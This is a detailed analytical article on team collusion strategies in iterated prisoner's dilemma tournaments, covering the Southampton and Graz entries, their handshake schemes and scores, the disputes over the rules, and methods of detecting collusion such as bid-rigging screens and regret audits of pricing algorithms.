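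With noise, tit-for-tat programs score only 2.25 against each other, so a member loses 0.65 by defecting on them. In the Southampton test field, where several of the eighteen strategies never retaliate, a member lost nothing on average by defecting. Always-defect scored 2.278 against the field, while tit-for-tat scored 2.245.

The remaining difference between a member and a tit-for-tat outsider comes from their matches against the team. A member earns about 1.7 points a round more than tit-for-tat does against another member, and about 1.8 less against the leader. In a team of two, the only member plays one match against its own copy and one against the leader, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The measured scores were almost equal, at 2.219 and 2.207. In a team of five, each member plays four matches against members and one against the leader. That puts it about 4.9 points ahead over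 23 matches, or 0.21 a round, and the measured gap was 0.19.

Rogers and colleagues give only part of this explanation, namely that members gain more from cooperating with one another than they lose to the leader. That is true of their larger teams, but the members also needed a field in which they lost little by defecting against strangers.

The 2005 noisy league had a less favourable field. Southampton's leader made Au's list of the league's top 25 programs, but none of the team's nineteen members did. Teammates made up a smaller share of the field than in the team-of-five experiment, and two other teams had entered 38 members that defected on strangers. Defecting on outsiders also gave up more points, because some of them coped well with noise. DBSz, for example, earned about 2.65 points a round from the programs it cooperated with. Still, the Southampton members were not uniformly bad.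 Au plotted the match scores of one member from each team, and the Graz and Li members' scores were skewed towards the low end, while the Southampton member's were not.

### Whether this beat tit-for-tat

Jennings said in the University of Southampton announcement that "our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", and Wired reported that tit-for-tat, the long-time champion, had lost its title. Critics objected within days. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what "beating" a strategy means.

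Jennings was right if beating tit-for-tat means finishing above it in the same tournament. Tit-for-tat did not reach the top ten of the 2004 league without noise. But the leader that won the noisy league played an opening that lost it some of the outsiders' cooperation, then played tit-for-tat against all of them. It cannot have won by handling outsiders better than tit-for-tat did, so it won because of its members' help. The organiser, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham, conceded to Wired that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the strategy would beat tit-for-tat in Axelrod's original format. The published design makes this easier to judge, because with one program per author, a Southampton leader would have no members and would just play tit-for-tat after an awkward opening.

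Tit-for-tat was also less dominant than the headlines implied, since Gradual and Adaptive had already outscored it in published work. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK*, Shalizi's blog post, argued that tit-for-tat matters because it does fairly well in a huge range of conditions, which one defeat does not disprove. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) supports a narrower version of this claim. It reran the original programs and confirmed that tit-for-tat was a leading strategy in that field, but other programs from the same tournament did better in noisier or more varied fields. Axelrod's entrants had mostly written programs that reciprocate, which suited tit-for-tat.

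CITP's *Tit for Tat*, an October 2004 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected instead to the scoring. Like Quiggin, it argued that the win depended on counting only the top entry, since the average Southampton program had apparently scored less than tit-for-tat. The post's author said in the comments that he would be impressed by a team whose members averaged more than if they had all played tit-for-tat.

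The objection is correct for play without noise, where two reciprocating programs can jointly earn no more than tit-for-tat already gives them. With noise, Southampton's design passes the test he set, at least in the controlled tournaments. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.245 against the eighteen strategies and earns about 2.25 against its own copies, so a team of five tit-for-tat programs would have averaged about 2.25 each. Southampton's team of five averaged 2.349, and even its team of two averaged 2.282.

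Tit-for-tat is a low standard in this field, though, since five test strategies outscored it under noise. A single copy of Gradual averaged 2.410 before any team entered. Nobody seems to have tested whether five copies would have averaged more than Southampton's five programs. The answer would depend on how well copies of Gradual recover from accidents when they play each other.

Defenders of the result replied that there are contests outside game theory in which only first place counts. In the comments on Crooked Timber, dsquared mentioned soldiers who die for an empire. Patri Friedman answered that soldiers cost a great deal before they die, whereas an extra tournament entry cost Southampton nothing. This is a good reply, and Rogers and colleagues themselves recommend entering as many programs as the rules permit. If each entry had carried a fee, Southampton would have had to pay for its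 winning margin, and the best team might have been much smaller.

Some critics thought the method broke the spirit of the game. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes the reception as mixed and quotes the complaint that the two prisoners are supposed to be unable to communicate. Southampton's programs communicated only through their moves, but they used a code that their authors had fixed before the contest. Two strangers in separate cells would have no such code, so the complaint is fair as a comment on the story of the prisoners, but it doesn't show that Southampton broke a rule.

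According to Slany and Kienreich, the call for entries stated that cooperating strategies could take part. Kendall said that nothing in the rules excluded what Southampton did, and he thought it would be impossible to prevent entrants from colluding. Slany and Kienreich had a stronger complaint about how the organisers applied the rules, because the organisers admitted 112 programs from Southampton but only one of the more than 10,000 clones from Graz. That decision may have determined who won, since the number of programs a team enters matters so much in this kind of contest.

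The critics and the winners also disagreed about whether such a team could survive outside a tournament. Jennings told Wired that, in early tests on a grid where players copy more successful neighbours, a reasonable number of colluders would eventually take over the whole population. Shalizi argued that members unrelated to their leader would die out because they gain nothing, and the leader would soon follow. Members related to their leader, as sterile worker insects are to their queen, would spread their own genes by helping it, but he said the game would then no longer really be a prisoner's dilemma.

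The two claims conflict less than they seem to. A block of colluders may well displace tit-for-tat players, particularly when there is noise, and still be vulnerable to a member that stops serving its leader. Jennings's remark, as Wired reported it, does not cover that case. Three years later, Rogers and colleagues still left for future work whether a team needs an explicit leader and how its members might exploit one another.

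## The Graz team's Godfather and Hitmen: shutting out impostors and weighing group size

Southampton's members could not detect an impostor that opened with the leader's code word and then always defected, because the real leader played exactly the same way. To address this, Slany and Kienreich designed a team called CosaNostra, whose programs repeat their handshake at irregular intervals until the match ends. The leader is the Godfather and the members are Hitmen. The Godfather defects against its Hitmen, which cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. Against outsiders, the Godfather plays OmegaTitForTat, which the Graz team also entered separately.

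### A handshake every 8 to 26 rounds

Each handshake takes three rounds. In the first, both programs give a signature by reversing their usual roles, with the Godfather cooperating and the Hitman defecting. In the second and third, the Hitman cooperates while the Godfather picks each move at random. The Hitman uses those two moves to determine when the next handshake is due, and both programs count down to it.

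| The Godfather's two moves | Rounds from the start of this handshake to the start of the next | Rounds of exploitation in between | Points the handshake costs the Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| D, C | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| C, D | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| D, D | 26 | 23 | 5 |

In the example that Slany and Kienreich print, the Godfather sends C and then D. With the usual payoffs, the exchange goes like this:

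| Stage | Godfather | Hitman | Godfather's points | Hitman's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round of exploitation | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| Signatures | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| First message move | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| Second message move | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| Next 16 rounds | D | C | 5 a round | 0 a round |

The Godfather always loses 5 points by sending the signature, because it earns nothing in a round that would otherwise have earned it 5. In the message, it loses nothing when it defects but loses 2 points each time it cooperates, because it earns 3 instead of 5. The total loss is therefore 5, 7 or 9 points, for zero, one or two cooperations.

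With random messages, handshakes start 17 rounds apart on average, and each lowers the Godfather's score by 7 points. A 200-round match has about twelve of them, so the Godfather collects roughly 915 of a possible 1,000 points from each Hitman. If it always sent D, D, it would collect 960, so varying the interval loses it about 45 points.

Hitmen do not recognise one another. When two of them meet, each opens with the signature defection instead of the cooperation that the other expects from the Godfather, so both defect for the rest of the match. This does not affect the Godfather's score, but it lowers theirs, and may partly explain the low scores that Au found for a Hitman in the 2005 noisy league.

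### When an outsider takes over a leader or a member

Slany and Kienreich call it a takeover when a team program misidentifies an outsider as its partner. A takeover of the Godfather does little damage. The Godfather defects, as it would to exploit a Hitman, but the outsider defects too, and both get 1 point. A real Hitman defects only in the signature round, so a defection at any other time shows that the opponent is an outsider, and the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat.

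A takeover of a Hitman is more serious, because the Hitman goes on cooperating while the outsider collects 5 points a round. The Hitman's real Godfather also defects nearly all the time, so the Hitman can detect an impostor only when it cooperates at the wrong moment. If the handshake came at a fixed interval of ten rounds, a program that cooperated in every tenth round could exploit the Hitman for the whole match, even if its author had never heard of CosaNostra. With the changing intervals, the same program's defections in rounds 2 and 3 would signal the 26-round interval, and its cooperation in round 11 would then reveal it as an impostor.

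The intervals also help shut out programs that move at random. Once a program that cooperates a tenth of the time has passed one signature check, its chance of reaching and passing the next is about 1% under the CosaNostra rules, compared with about 5% if the interval were fixed at ten rounds. Most of the improvement comes from the length of the intervals, because a program that rarely cooperates usually signals the longest one and then has to defect 23 times in a row.

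The first check is much weaker because it consists of a single move. Any program that opens by cooperating passes it, and the printed code then makes the Hitman cooperate for at least three rounds. Tit-for-tat's move in round 4 reveals that it is an impostor, and the Hitman defects from round 5 onwards. GRIM happens to do far better. It cooperates in round 1, then responds to the Hitman's signature defection by defecting in every later round, which is how a Godfather would signal a 26-round interval. The Hitman therefore cooperates from round 2 to round 26 and detects the mistake only when GRIM fails to cooperate in round 27. GRIM scores about 100 points more against each Hitman than it would against a program that always defects.

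Slany and Kienreich concluded that no other strategy was likely to take over a Hitman. This is reasonable for accidental takeovers that last a whole match, but not for an impostor whose author knows the rules, because the program playing the Godfather's part also chooses the interval. An impostor could cooperate in rounds 1, 27, 53 and so on, defect in all the others, and earn the full 960 points from every Hitman it met. Slany and Kienreich suggested lengthening each interval by a rule shared only by the Godfather and the Hitman. They wanted to save points, since an opponent that has passed several checks is probably genuine, but a secret rule would also stop an impostor whose author knew only the published table.

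Repeated checks still limit the damage from a less well-informed impostor. With the single handshake that Rogers and colleagues used, an outsider that happened to play the leader's code word and then always defected could exploit a member for the rest of the match. A Hitman would stop cooperating with the same outsider after at most 25 rounds.

### How the Godfather fared against outsiders

OmegaTitForTat, which the Godfather plays against outsiders, is tit-for-tat with two counters added. One counts how many times in a row the opponent has changed its move. When it reaches three, the program treats the two sides as stuck in alternating retaliation and cooperates twice to end it. The other measures how erratic the opponent is, and once it reaches eight, the program defects for good. In the Graz team's own test against eight standard strategies, OmegaTitForTat scored 5,978 points, GRIM 5,538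 and tit-for-tat 5,180.

Slany and Kienreich had the Godfather open with cooperation so that it could keep cooperating with unforgiving programs, and they named GRIM as the extreme case. But in the code they printed, the Godfather defects once when it finds that its opponent is not a Hitman, then switches to OmegaTitForTat. It therefore defects in round 2 against any outsider that opens with cooperation. Against tit-for-tat the Godfather loses only 3 points, because OmegaTitForTat's two extra cooperations end the alternating retaliation by round 8, but against GRIM the defection ends cooperation for the rest of the match and the Godfather loses nearly 400 points.

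If the 2004 version worked the same way, this would explain why the Godfather scored less than OmegaTitForTat in that year's noise-free league. The Godfather had fewer than ten members and finished sixth with 96,291 points. OmegaTitForTat scored 100,604 with no members. The Godfather's Hitmen should have put it well ahead, so it must have done worse against outsiders. One or two dozen unforgiving programs in a field of 223 would be enough to account for the gap.

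In 2005 the Godfather, supported by 20 Hitmen, won the noise-free league of 192 programs outright. Slany and Kienreich give no scores for that league, so the size of the win is unclear. OmegaTitForTat did not take part, for reasons its authors said they never learned, so the most useful comparison is missing. One league is also weak evidence for a design, because the result depends on which other programs enter. Li, Hingston and Kendall (2011) start from this point in *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*.

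### What noise did to the handshake

Slany and Kienreich did not design CosaNostra for noise, but its Godfathers were the second-best team in the 2004 noisy league. In the 2005 noisy league, the handshake failed almost completely. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, counted how often each pair of moves occurred in that league when the leaders of the Southampton, Li and Graz teams played their own members.

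| Pairing | Leader exploits member | Both defect | Both cooperate | Member exploits leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 64% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Li | 47% | 38% | 10% | 6% |
| Graz | 10% | 77% | 2% | 10% |
| Two programs that always defect, with noise of 1 in 10 | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |

The Graz row is almost the same as the last row, which comes from simple arithmetic. The Godfather and its Hitmen played like strangers who always defected on each other. The leader exploited a member in only a few rounds, about as many as accidents alone would produce.

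This is because, under the handshake's rules, a single wrong move by either program breaks the partnership, either immediately or soon after by putting the two countdowns out of step. At a noise level of 1 in 10, both programs get through a round without a slip 81% of the time, so the first slip comes after about five rounds on average. The programs then have no way to find each other again. Checking more often protects against impostors, but here it also gave the programs more chances to reject a genuine partner.

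Such a team is worse than useless to its author. A leader gains (T − P) points a round over its rivals for each member it exploits, but the Godfather got only P from its Hitmen, just as outsiders did. The Hitmen harmed outsiders as much as the other teams' members did. In all three teams, between 61% and 64% of members' rounds against programs from outside the teams were mutual defection.

Slany and Kienreich suggested letting a program accept a certain number of mistakes before it rejects its partner. Rogers and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by sending their code words in error-correcting codes. A more tolerant Hitman would take longer to reject its Godfather, but it would also take longer to reject GRIM.

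### The refused army of clones

The Graz team entered a second group in 2004, an Emperor and 11,110 clones, which used the same handshake as the Godfather and the Hitmen. The rules required a different name for every program, so the clones were numbered. Slany and Kienreich had asked the organisers whether they would accept teams, and took an email from Graham Kendall on 29 May 2004 as encouragement. They say they would otherwise have entered many more members under false names. The organisers admitted only the Emperor and one clone.

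The two authors then calculated how they would have done with extra members. The last two columns show these projections, not actual results.

| | Actual score | With 100 more members | With 10,000 more members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfather | 96,291 | 196,291 | 10,096,291 |
| Southampton's winner | 117,057 | 137,057 | 2,117,057 |
| OmegaTitForTat | 100,604 | 120,604 | 2,100,604 |

The Graz team describes these as wins by 43% and 800%. The first figure matches their table, but in the second case the Godfather has 4.8 times Southampton's score, a lead of about 380%. Allowing about 85 points for the handshakes with each added member cuts the 43% lead to about 37%.

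The Godfather finished 20,766 points behind Southampton's winner. Each extra member would have closed the gap by 800 points, or a little over 700 after the handshakes, so about thirty more, far fewer than the full army of clones, would have put it in first place. That supports the Graz team's complaint that the organisers' decision settled who won. But there was a practical case for refusing the whole army, because admitting it would have raised the number of matches in a league from about 25,000 to about 64 million. Slany and Kienreich say the organisers' actual reasons were never entirely clear to them.

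The Graz team went further and conjectured that its programs were vastly more efficient than Southampton's, assuming that more than 100 Southampton programs had worked together. But Southampton's winner most likely exploited only the 27 members of its own team. It beat GRIM by about 610 points for each of those members, not far below the 800 that the payoffs allow, so there is little reason to think that Southampton wasted them.

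### Four kinds of team

Slany and Kienreich also asked which kinds of team win and how large they have to be. They sorted teams by whether one program exploits the rest and by how the members treat outsiders.

| | Members reciprocate with outsiders | Members always defect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **All members are equals** | Democracy during peace | Democracy at war |
| **One leader exploits the others** | Empire during peace | Empire at war |

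For simplicity, their comparison assumes that matches are so long that the handshake has no effect on scores, and that teammates always recognise each other. It also assumes that outsiders play well and reciprocate, so they earn R from one another and from peaceful teams, and P from members that defect on them. As before, each program plays *n* matches, *m* of them against members of the team in question. Scores are in points per round, added up over the *n* matches.

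Suppose first that a hostile team of *m* equals meets peaceful equals in the same tournament. Each program's score is then:

- peaceful equal: R(*n* − *m*) + P*m*
- hostile equal: R*m* + P(*n* − *m*)

If *m* of the *n* programs in a field are hostile, each hostile program leads each peaceful one by (R − P)(2*m* − *n*). For any payoffs with R greater than P, this lead is positive only if the hostile programs make up more than half the field. In a field of 100 with 20 hostile programs, each hostile program scores 140 and each peaceful one 260. Each hostile program loses 2 points a round against all 80 strangers, while each stranger loses 2 points a round only against the 20 hostile programs.

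A leader changes this, because it need not join in the fighting. It earns R(*n* − *m*) + T*m* whether its members are peaceful or hostile. That is (T − R)*m* more than the R*n* earned by each program in a peaceful team of equals, or 2 points a round for each member. If a peaceful and a hostile team of the same size compete, each with a leader, the hostile team's leader finishes (R − P)*m* ahead, because the other leader gets only P from the *m* hostile members. Slany and Kienreich observe that hostility does not raise the leader's own score. The hostile members reduce everyone else's score and take the retaliation themselves.

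The Graz team also claims that hostile equals can beat a leader if they outnumber the leader's members by a factor of more than (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 with the usual payoffs. Their proof gives the hostile equals R from every outsider, although their first proof gives hostile programs only P from outsiders. The claim is therefore right only if the two teams make up the whole field. If outsiders are present and return the hostility, the hostile equals must number more than half the field plus half the leader's membership. Against a leader with 20 members in a field of 100, that means more than 60 programs, whereas the original formula gives 40.

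The next result drops the assumption that the leader plays outsiders as well as anyone. Let A be the average score a round that the best individual program earns from non-team programs, and let B be the leader's lower average. With peaceful members, the leader wins if

B(*n* − *m*) + T*m* > A*n*, which means *m* > *n*(A − B)/(T − B)

Hostile members also hold the rival down to P in *m* of its matches, so the leader then wins if

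B(*n* − *m*) + T*m* > A(*n* − *m*) + P*m*, which means *m* > *n*(A − B)/(T − B − P + A)

For a field of 100 and a rival that averages 2.6, the leader needs more members than these:

| Leader's average against non-team programs | Peaceful members | Hostile members |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 13.0 |
| 1.5 | 31.4 | 21.6 |

A leader that plays slightly worse than its best rival needs five peaceful members or three hostile ones to win. Even a leader that earns only 1.5 points a round from outsiders can win if the members make up about a quarter of the field and attack all outsiders.

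When two hostile teams compete, a larger team can also make up for weaker play by its leader. If the leaders average 2.5 and 2.6 against non-team programs, and the stronger leader's team has 20 members in a field of 100, the weaker leader's team needs 22. Between teams of equal size, the one whose leader scores better against non-team programs should win.

### Where noise and rival teams change the results

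The rule that hostile equals need half the field depends on outsiders scoring well against each other, which noise prevents. If R and P are replaced with the scores that members and tit-for-tat programs earn at a noise level of 1 in 10, hostile equals overtake tit-for-tat once they make up about 28% of the field. This figure assumes that teammates always recognise each other. Noise removes the whole advantage for a team with a handshake as fragile as CosaNostra's, as the 2005 results show.

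Rival teams are a problem for most of the formulas, which allow for only one hostile group. The 2005 noisy league had three such groups, with 57 members among 165 programs. When programs outside these teams played each other, both cooperated in 31% of rounds and both defected in another 31%. Across the whole league, according to Au and Nau, mutual cooperation was 13% and mutual defection was 55%.

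This also lowered the teams' own scores. Southampton's twenty programs averaged 379.9 points a match and Li's 351.7, while tit-for-tat, which finished 33rd, averaged 388.2. In the Southampton group's controlled tournaments, with no rival team present, its programs had averaged more than tit-for-tat.

Each leader also lost points to the other teams' members. Au recalculated the league with equal numbers of members removed from all three teams. For each member removed per team, the average of his own best program, DBSz, rose by 3.9 points a match. The average of Southampton's leader rose by 0.33, because it gained slightly more from the removal of two hostile members than it lost from the removal of one of its own. When all three teams grow together, even the winning leader therefore scores a little less, but it stays ahead because outsiders lose about twelve times as much.

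## Entries under a false name, and whether collusion can be detected from play

Slany and Kienreich entered another group in 2004 under the name Constantin Ionescu, a student they had invented. It had a leader called LORD and a member called PEON, both variants of the CosaNostra programs, and it also cooperated imperfectly with the Godfather's team. Writing as Ionescu from a free email account hosted in Romania, they claimed that he studied "informatica" at the technical school in Timisoara. They added typing errors, grammatical slips and sloppy formatting to make the email look authentic. Ionescu asked the organisers to copy PEON as often as possible, but the organisers admitted only one copy.

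According to Slany and Kienreich, the organisers apparently never noticed the deception. In 2005 LORD finished fifth of 192 in the noise-free league that the Godfather won. Without scores for that league, it is unclear how much LORD's teammates helped it, or whether they included some of the Godfather's 20 Hitmen. The story comes only from the two men who carried out the deception, and the organisers may have suspected something and let it pass.

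A false name gets around any limit on entries per author and makes one author's work look like the work of several. Anyone who saw LORD profit from a Hitman attributed to a student in Timisoara would have had to guess whether the student had colluded with LORD's author in Graz or had hit on the handshake by luck. In fact, both programs came from the same author, which no one could have learned from the moves.

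### How two weak programs came under suspicion

In the same year, Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion where there was probably none. The organisers ran a league of 50 programs with one entry per team, which was supposed to keep group strategies out. Jia-wei Li's APavlov won it, 1.2% ahead of OmegaTitForTat. The narrow defeat made the Graz authors look closely at the results, and they found three entries at the bottom that had scored less than a program that moves at random. They examined the matches of two of them, ALT and TCO3:

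| Opponent | Opponent's moves | Suspect's moves |
|---|---|---|
| APavlov | C C D D C C D D D D D D D | C D D C C D D C C C C C C |
| OmegaTitForTat | C C D D C C D D C C D D D | C D D C C D D C C D D C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D D C C D D C C D D | C D D C C D D C C D D C |

ALT and TCO3 played identical moves in the first two matches, and only TCO3's moves are shown for the third. From round 9, APavlov defected in every round while the suspects kept cooperating. The same happened with OmegaTitForTat from round 12, but not with tit-for-tat. This looks very much like a handshake followed by exploitation, and it benefited the two programs at the top of the table.

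Slany and Kienreich swore on their honour that they had not built collusion into OmegaTitForTat or entered the suspects. They concluded that the mistake-correcting routines in APavlov and OmegaTitForTat had accidentally triggered a switch to unconditional cooperation in the suspects. The suspects, which someone else had entered, then acted as Hitmen, in CosaNostra's terms, for these two programs.

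A simpler explanation, which fits every printed move and needs no trigger, is that after the first round the suspects always play the opposite of the opponent's previous move. Under this rule, the suspects cooperate permanently once the opponent starts to defect in every round. The organisers had entered a standard program, NEG, that follows the same rule, and it finished directly above the three lowest entries. A dozen moves per match cannot prove that ALT and TCO3 used the rule throughout, but their scores of 16,934 and 16,228 are close to NEG's 17,176.

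OmegaTitForTat's counter for erratic play explains its side of the match. In the published code, the program updates the counter as follows:

- It adds a point when the opponent changes its move.
- It adds another when the opponent's move differs from its own in the same round.
- It subtracts a point when the opponent cooperates twice in a row.

OmegaTitForTat copies the suspect's previous move, while the suspect plays the opposite of OmegaTitForTat's, so play repeats every four rounds: both cooperate, only the suspect defects, both defect, and only OmegaTitForTat defects. Each cycle adds three points to the counter, which reaches 2 in round 5, 5 in round 9 and 8 in round 13, when OmegaTitForTat starts to defect permanently. The routine that repairs alternating retaliation never runs, because the suspects never change their move three times in a row.

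In a 200-round match against such an opponent, OmegaTitForTat would earn 967 points and the opponent 27. Tit-for-tat would stay in the cycle and earn 450. An author who had never heard of ALT or TCO3 could therefore earn over 500 points more than tit-for-tat against each of them by taking a sensible precaution against random play.

Slany and Kienreich looked for a control and reported that the suspects did not cooperate in this way when standard programs defected, but their printed example is tit-for-tat, which never keeps defecting against this rule. A match against always-defect, which was also in the league, would have been more informative, because a member waiting for a handshake should stop cooperating with always-defect, whereas a program that plays opposites would cooperate to the end.

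The two authors concluded that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when programs have simple triggers that reasonable play can set off. That is too strong for this case, since one more match could have shown whether the suspects favoured particular programs. The conclusion applies better to whether any favouritism was deliberate, which would still be uncertain after such a match because a program may favour others by accident.

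### What the undecidability proof covers

Slany and Kienreich also offered a theoretical argument based on undecidability. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs.

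For their "Simplified Collusion problem", the Graz authors take two deterministic programs that each write out a list of Cs and Ds, and two numbers, *i* and *j*. The problem is to determine whether, after the first *i* moves, one program defects *j* times in a row while the other cooperates *j* times in a row. The first *i* moves correspond to a handshake and the next *j* to exploitation. The proof shows that a detector for this pattern would also solve the halting problem:

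1. Suppose that a detector exists that always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program M, for which we want to know whether it stops.
3. Write a program N1 that first runs M and, only if M stops, writes C and then D.
4. Write a program N2 that simply writes C and C.
5. Give N1 and N2 to the detector, with *i* and *j* both set to 1. If M stops, N1 defects in round 2 while N2 cooperates, so the answer is yes. If M runs for ever, N1 never writes a move, so the answer is no.
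6. The detector has now determined whether M stops. Since no program can do this for every M, the detector cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it uses a loose definition of collusion. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that always-defect and always-cooperate would count as colluding, and that formal methods alone cannot settle what collusion is. The programs in the definition do not read each other's moves, so it does not involve recognition, and the "collusion" in the proof consists of a single round.

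The theorem also applies only if programs can run without a time limit. In a match of 200 rounds with a time limit, N1 has to finish running M before its first move or forfeit. The organiser can find out whether the pattern occurs by playing the match instead of predicting N1's moves, and a round-robin tournament includes every match anyway.

Predicting how a program would treat opponents it has not met is harder. Over 200 rounds, a deterministic program can face about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ different sequences of moves by its opponent, far too many to try. But there are only 32,768 possible openings of fifteen moves, the length of Southampton's longest handshake. An organiser could play each of them against a suspect, defect from then on, and see whether the suspect keeps cooperating. This would expose a Southampton member, but it would also flag NEG and every other program that cooperates with a constant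 defector.

Reading the code would often be quicker. The printed source of the Hitman is about a page long, and one of its variables records whether the opponent has "played so far like Godfather". An author with something to hide would choose other names, and not all programs are so easy to read. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that the source code of a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They also warn against relying on test runs, since a designer can hide collusion in situations the tester never tries. Their example is Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

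### Screens for rigged bids

Competition authorities have a similar problem with firms that rig bids. The firms agree beforehand which of them will win a contract, and the others submit bids that are meant to lose. Investigators can look for such agreements with screens, which are statistics calculated from the bids and tend to change when firms collude. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of cartels in railway construction, uses the average bid, the spread of all bids and of the losing bids, the highest bid and the ranking. Researchers then train a program to predict collusion from a combination of screens, which requires no record of what the firms said to one another.

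Screens work best when every bidder belongs to the cartel. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains that honest outsiders' bids distort the pattern, so conventional methods miss it. One remedy is to calculate the statistics for small groups of firms instead of whole tenders. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) uses groups of three, because most screens do not work with two bids and groups of four would miss the smallest cartels in its data. Two firms colluding on their own, like a leader with a single member, would be hard to detect this way.

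False alarms are a problem even with plentiful data, because honest bidders often behave alike. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this similarity in a market on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where firms called builders bid to supply the next block of transactions. They used 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then calculated how strongly the remaining parts moved together for each pair of bidders.

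To flag no more than 5% of the pairs that Xu and colleagues treated as honest, a screen would have to ignore every correlation below 0.81. The threshold drops to 0.50 if one also excludes pairs that bid at the same time, on the assumption that they share equipment. If honest bidders were independent, a threshold of about 0.025 would be enough. Watching for longer did not help. With thirty times as many rounds for the same 55 pairs, the level expected from chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed level only fell from 0.910 to 0.893.

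These thresholds may be too high. They are based on the assumption that all the remaining pairs were honest, and a few undetected colluders among them would make high correlations look normal. The clearest false alarms do not depend on that assumption. Five pairs of bidders had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but in each pair one operator held both identities, which the market allows. A screen for conspiracies would flag these pairs first.

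Even a 5% error rate is high when there are many pairs to check. The 2005 single-entry league had 1,225 pairs of programs, so a screen with that error rate would wrongly flag about 60 of them. If the organisers had disqualified programs on the evidence against ALT and TCO3, APavlov would have lost its win and OmegaTitForTat its second place.

Screens that examine one bidder at a time can miss collusion entirely. Xu and colleagues prove that bidders can lower a seller's revenue by coordinating only how their bids relate to each other, so each bidder's own record looks normal.

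Xu and colleagues propose counting independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. When they grouped 40 bidding identities into 23 operators, the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, rose from 0.066 to 0.228. A contest organiser who established who was behind each entry would have caught Constantin Ionescu without analysing any moves. But the grouping relied mainly on ownership labels. When the researchers grouped bidders by behaviour alone, the index rose by 42% to 143%, depending on their settings.

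### Audits of a program's replies

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they hold firms liable for fixing prices. Parallel prices alone are weak evidence, because firms that watch their rivals may arrive at them independently, and pricing programs can reach high prices without communicating. Hartline and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no evidence of an agreement. A seller passes if its prices were roughly the best replies to the market it faced, including its rivals' prices.

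The test measures *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller used, the auditor estimates how much more it would have earned by switching to some other price every time it used that one, with its rivals' prices unchanged. If *p*ₜ is the seller's price in round *t*, *u*ₜ its profit in that round, and σ a rule that replaces each price with another, the regret over *T* rounds is

max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

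A competitive seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns. Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the auditor has to consider each price separately. One seller can tell which customers will pay little, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it would pass a test that checked only for that. But it would have earned more by replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60, so 0.66 was not a best reply.

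In the prisoner's dilemma, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on how collusion is defined. Defecting is always the best reply in a single round, so a program's regret is what it would have gained by defecting in the rounds where it cooperated.

| Situation | Moves | Regret a round |
|---|---|---|
| Leader exploiting a member | D against C | 0 |
| Member serving its leader | C against D | 1 |
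| Member attacking an outsider that retaliates | D against D | 0 |
| TCO3 after OmegaTitForTat has given up on it | C against D | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat cooperating with tit-for-tat | C against C | 2 |

A leader has no regret in the matches where it exploits members, while two honest tit-for-tat programs have the most regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists as an advantage of the regret test that it can identify sellers whose programs learn "collusive strategies like tit-for-tat". This is an advantage in a market, where cooperation between sellers costs customers money. The test would be useless for finding teams in a tournament, where cooperation is the point of the game.

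TCO3 has the same regret as a real team member, although it probably wasn't helping any other program. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may fail the test without having colluded. They consider the standard fair because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a seller can adopt one whatever its rivals do. Their argument is reasonable for large online sellers, but under such a rule a firm would break the law simply by using a bad pricing algorithm.

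The first version of the audit also required sellers to use every possible price occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what each price would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. It uses worst-case assumptions about prices a seller never tried, which lets more of the competitive sellers pass, though some may still fail for lack of data.

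Colluding sellers can also pass the audit if the auditor doesn't know their costs, because a high price may look like the best reply of a seller whose costs are high. Hartline and colleagues found in simulations that sellers that had learned to charge too much failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry before relying on the result.

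This kind of audit also cannot show what a program would have done in other circumstances. Hartline and colleagues prove this with a program that secretly tosses a coin at the start to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the competitive one runs, the record contains no trace of the other. Similarly, a Southampton member that never met a teammate would leave the same record as always-defect, apart from its opening moves.

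An auditor who can test a program directly has more evidence. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose taking a copy that has stopped learning and recording the price it would charge after every possible combination of recent prices. They then map which combination leads to which. If two sellers keep prices high by threatening a price war, any price cut leads first to low prices and then back to high ones, so many paths on the map run through the same point. Across 1,800 pairs of pricing programs that had learned by trial and error, a measure of this bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level.

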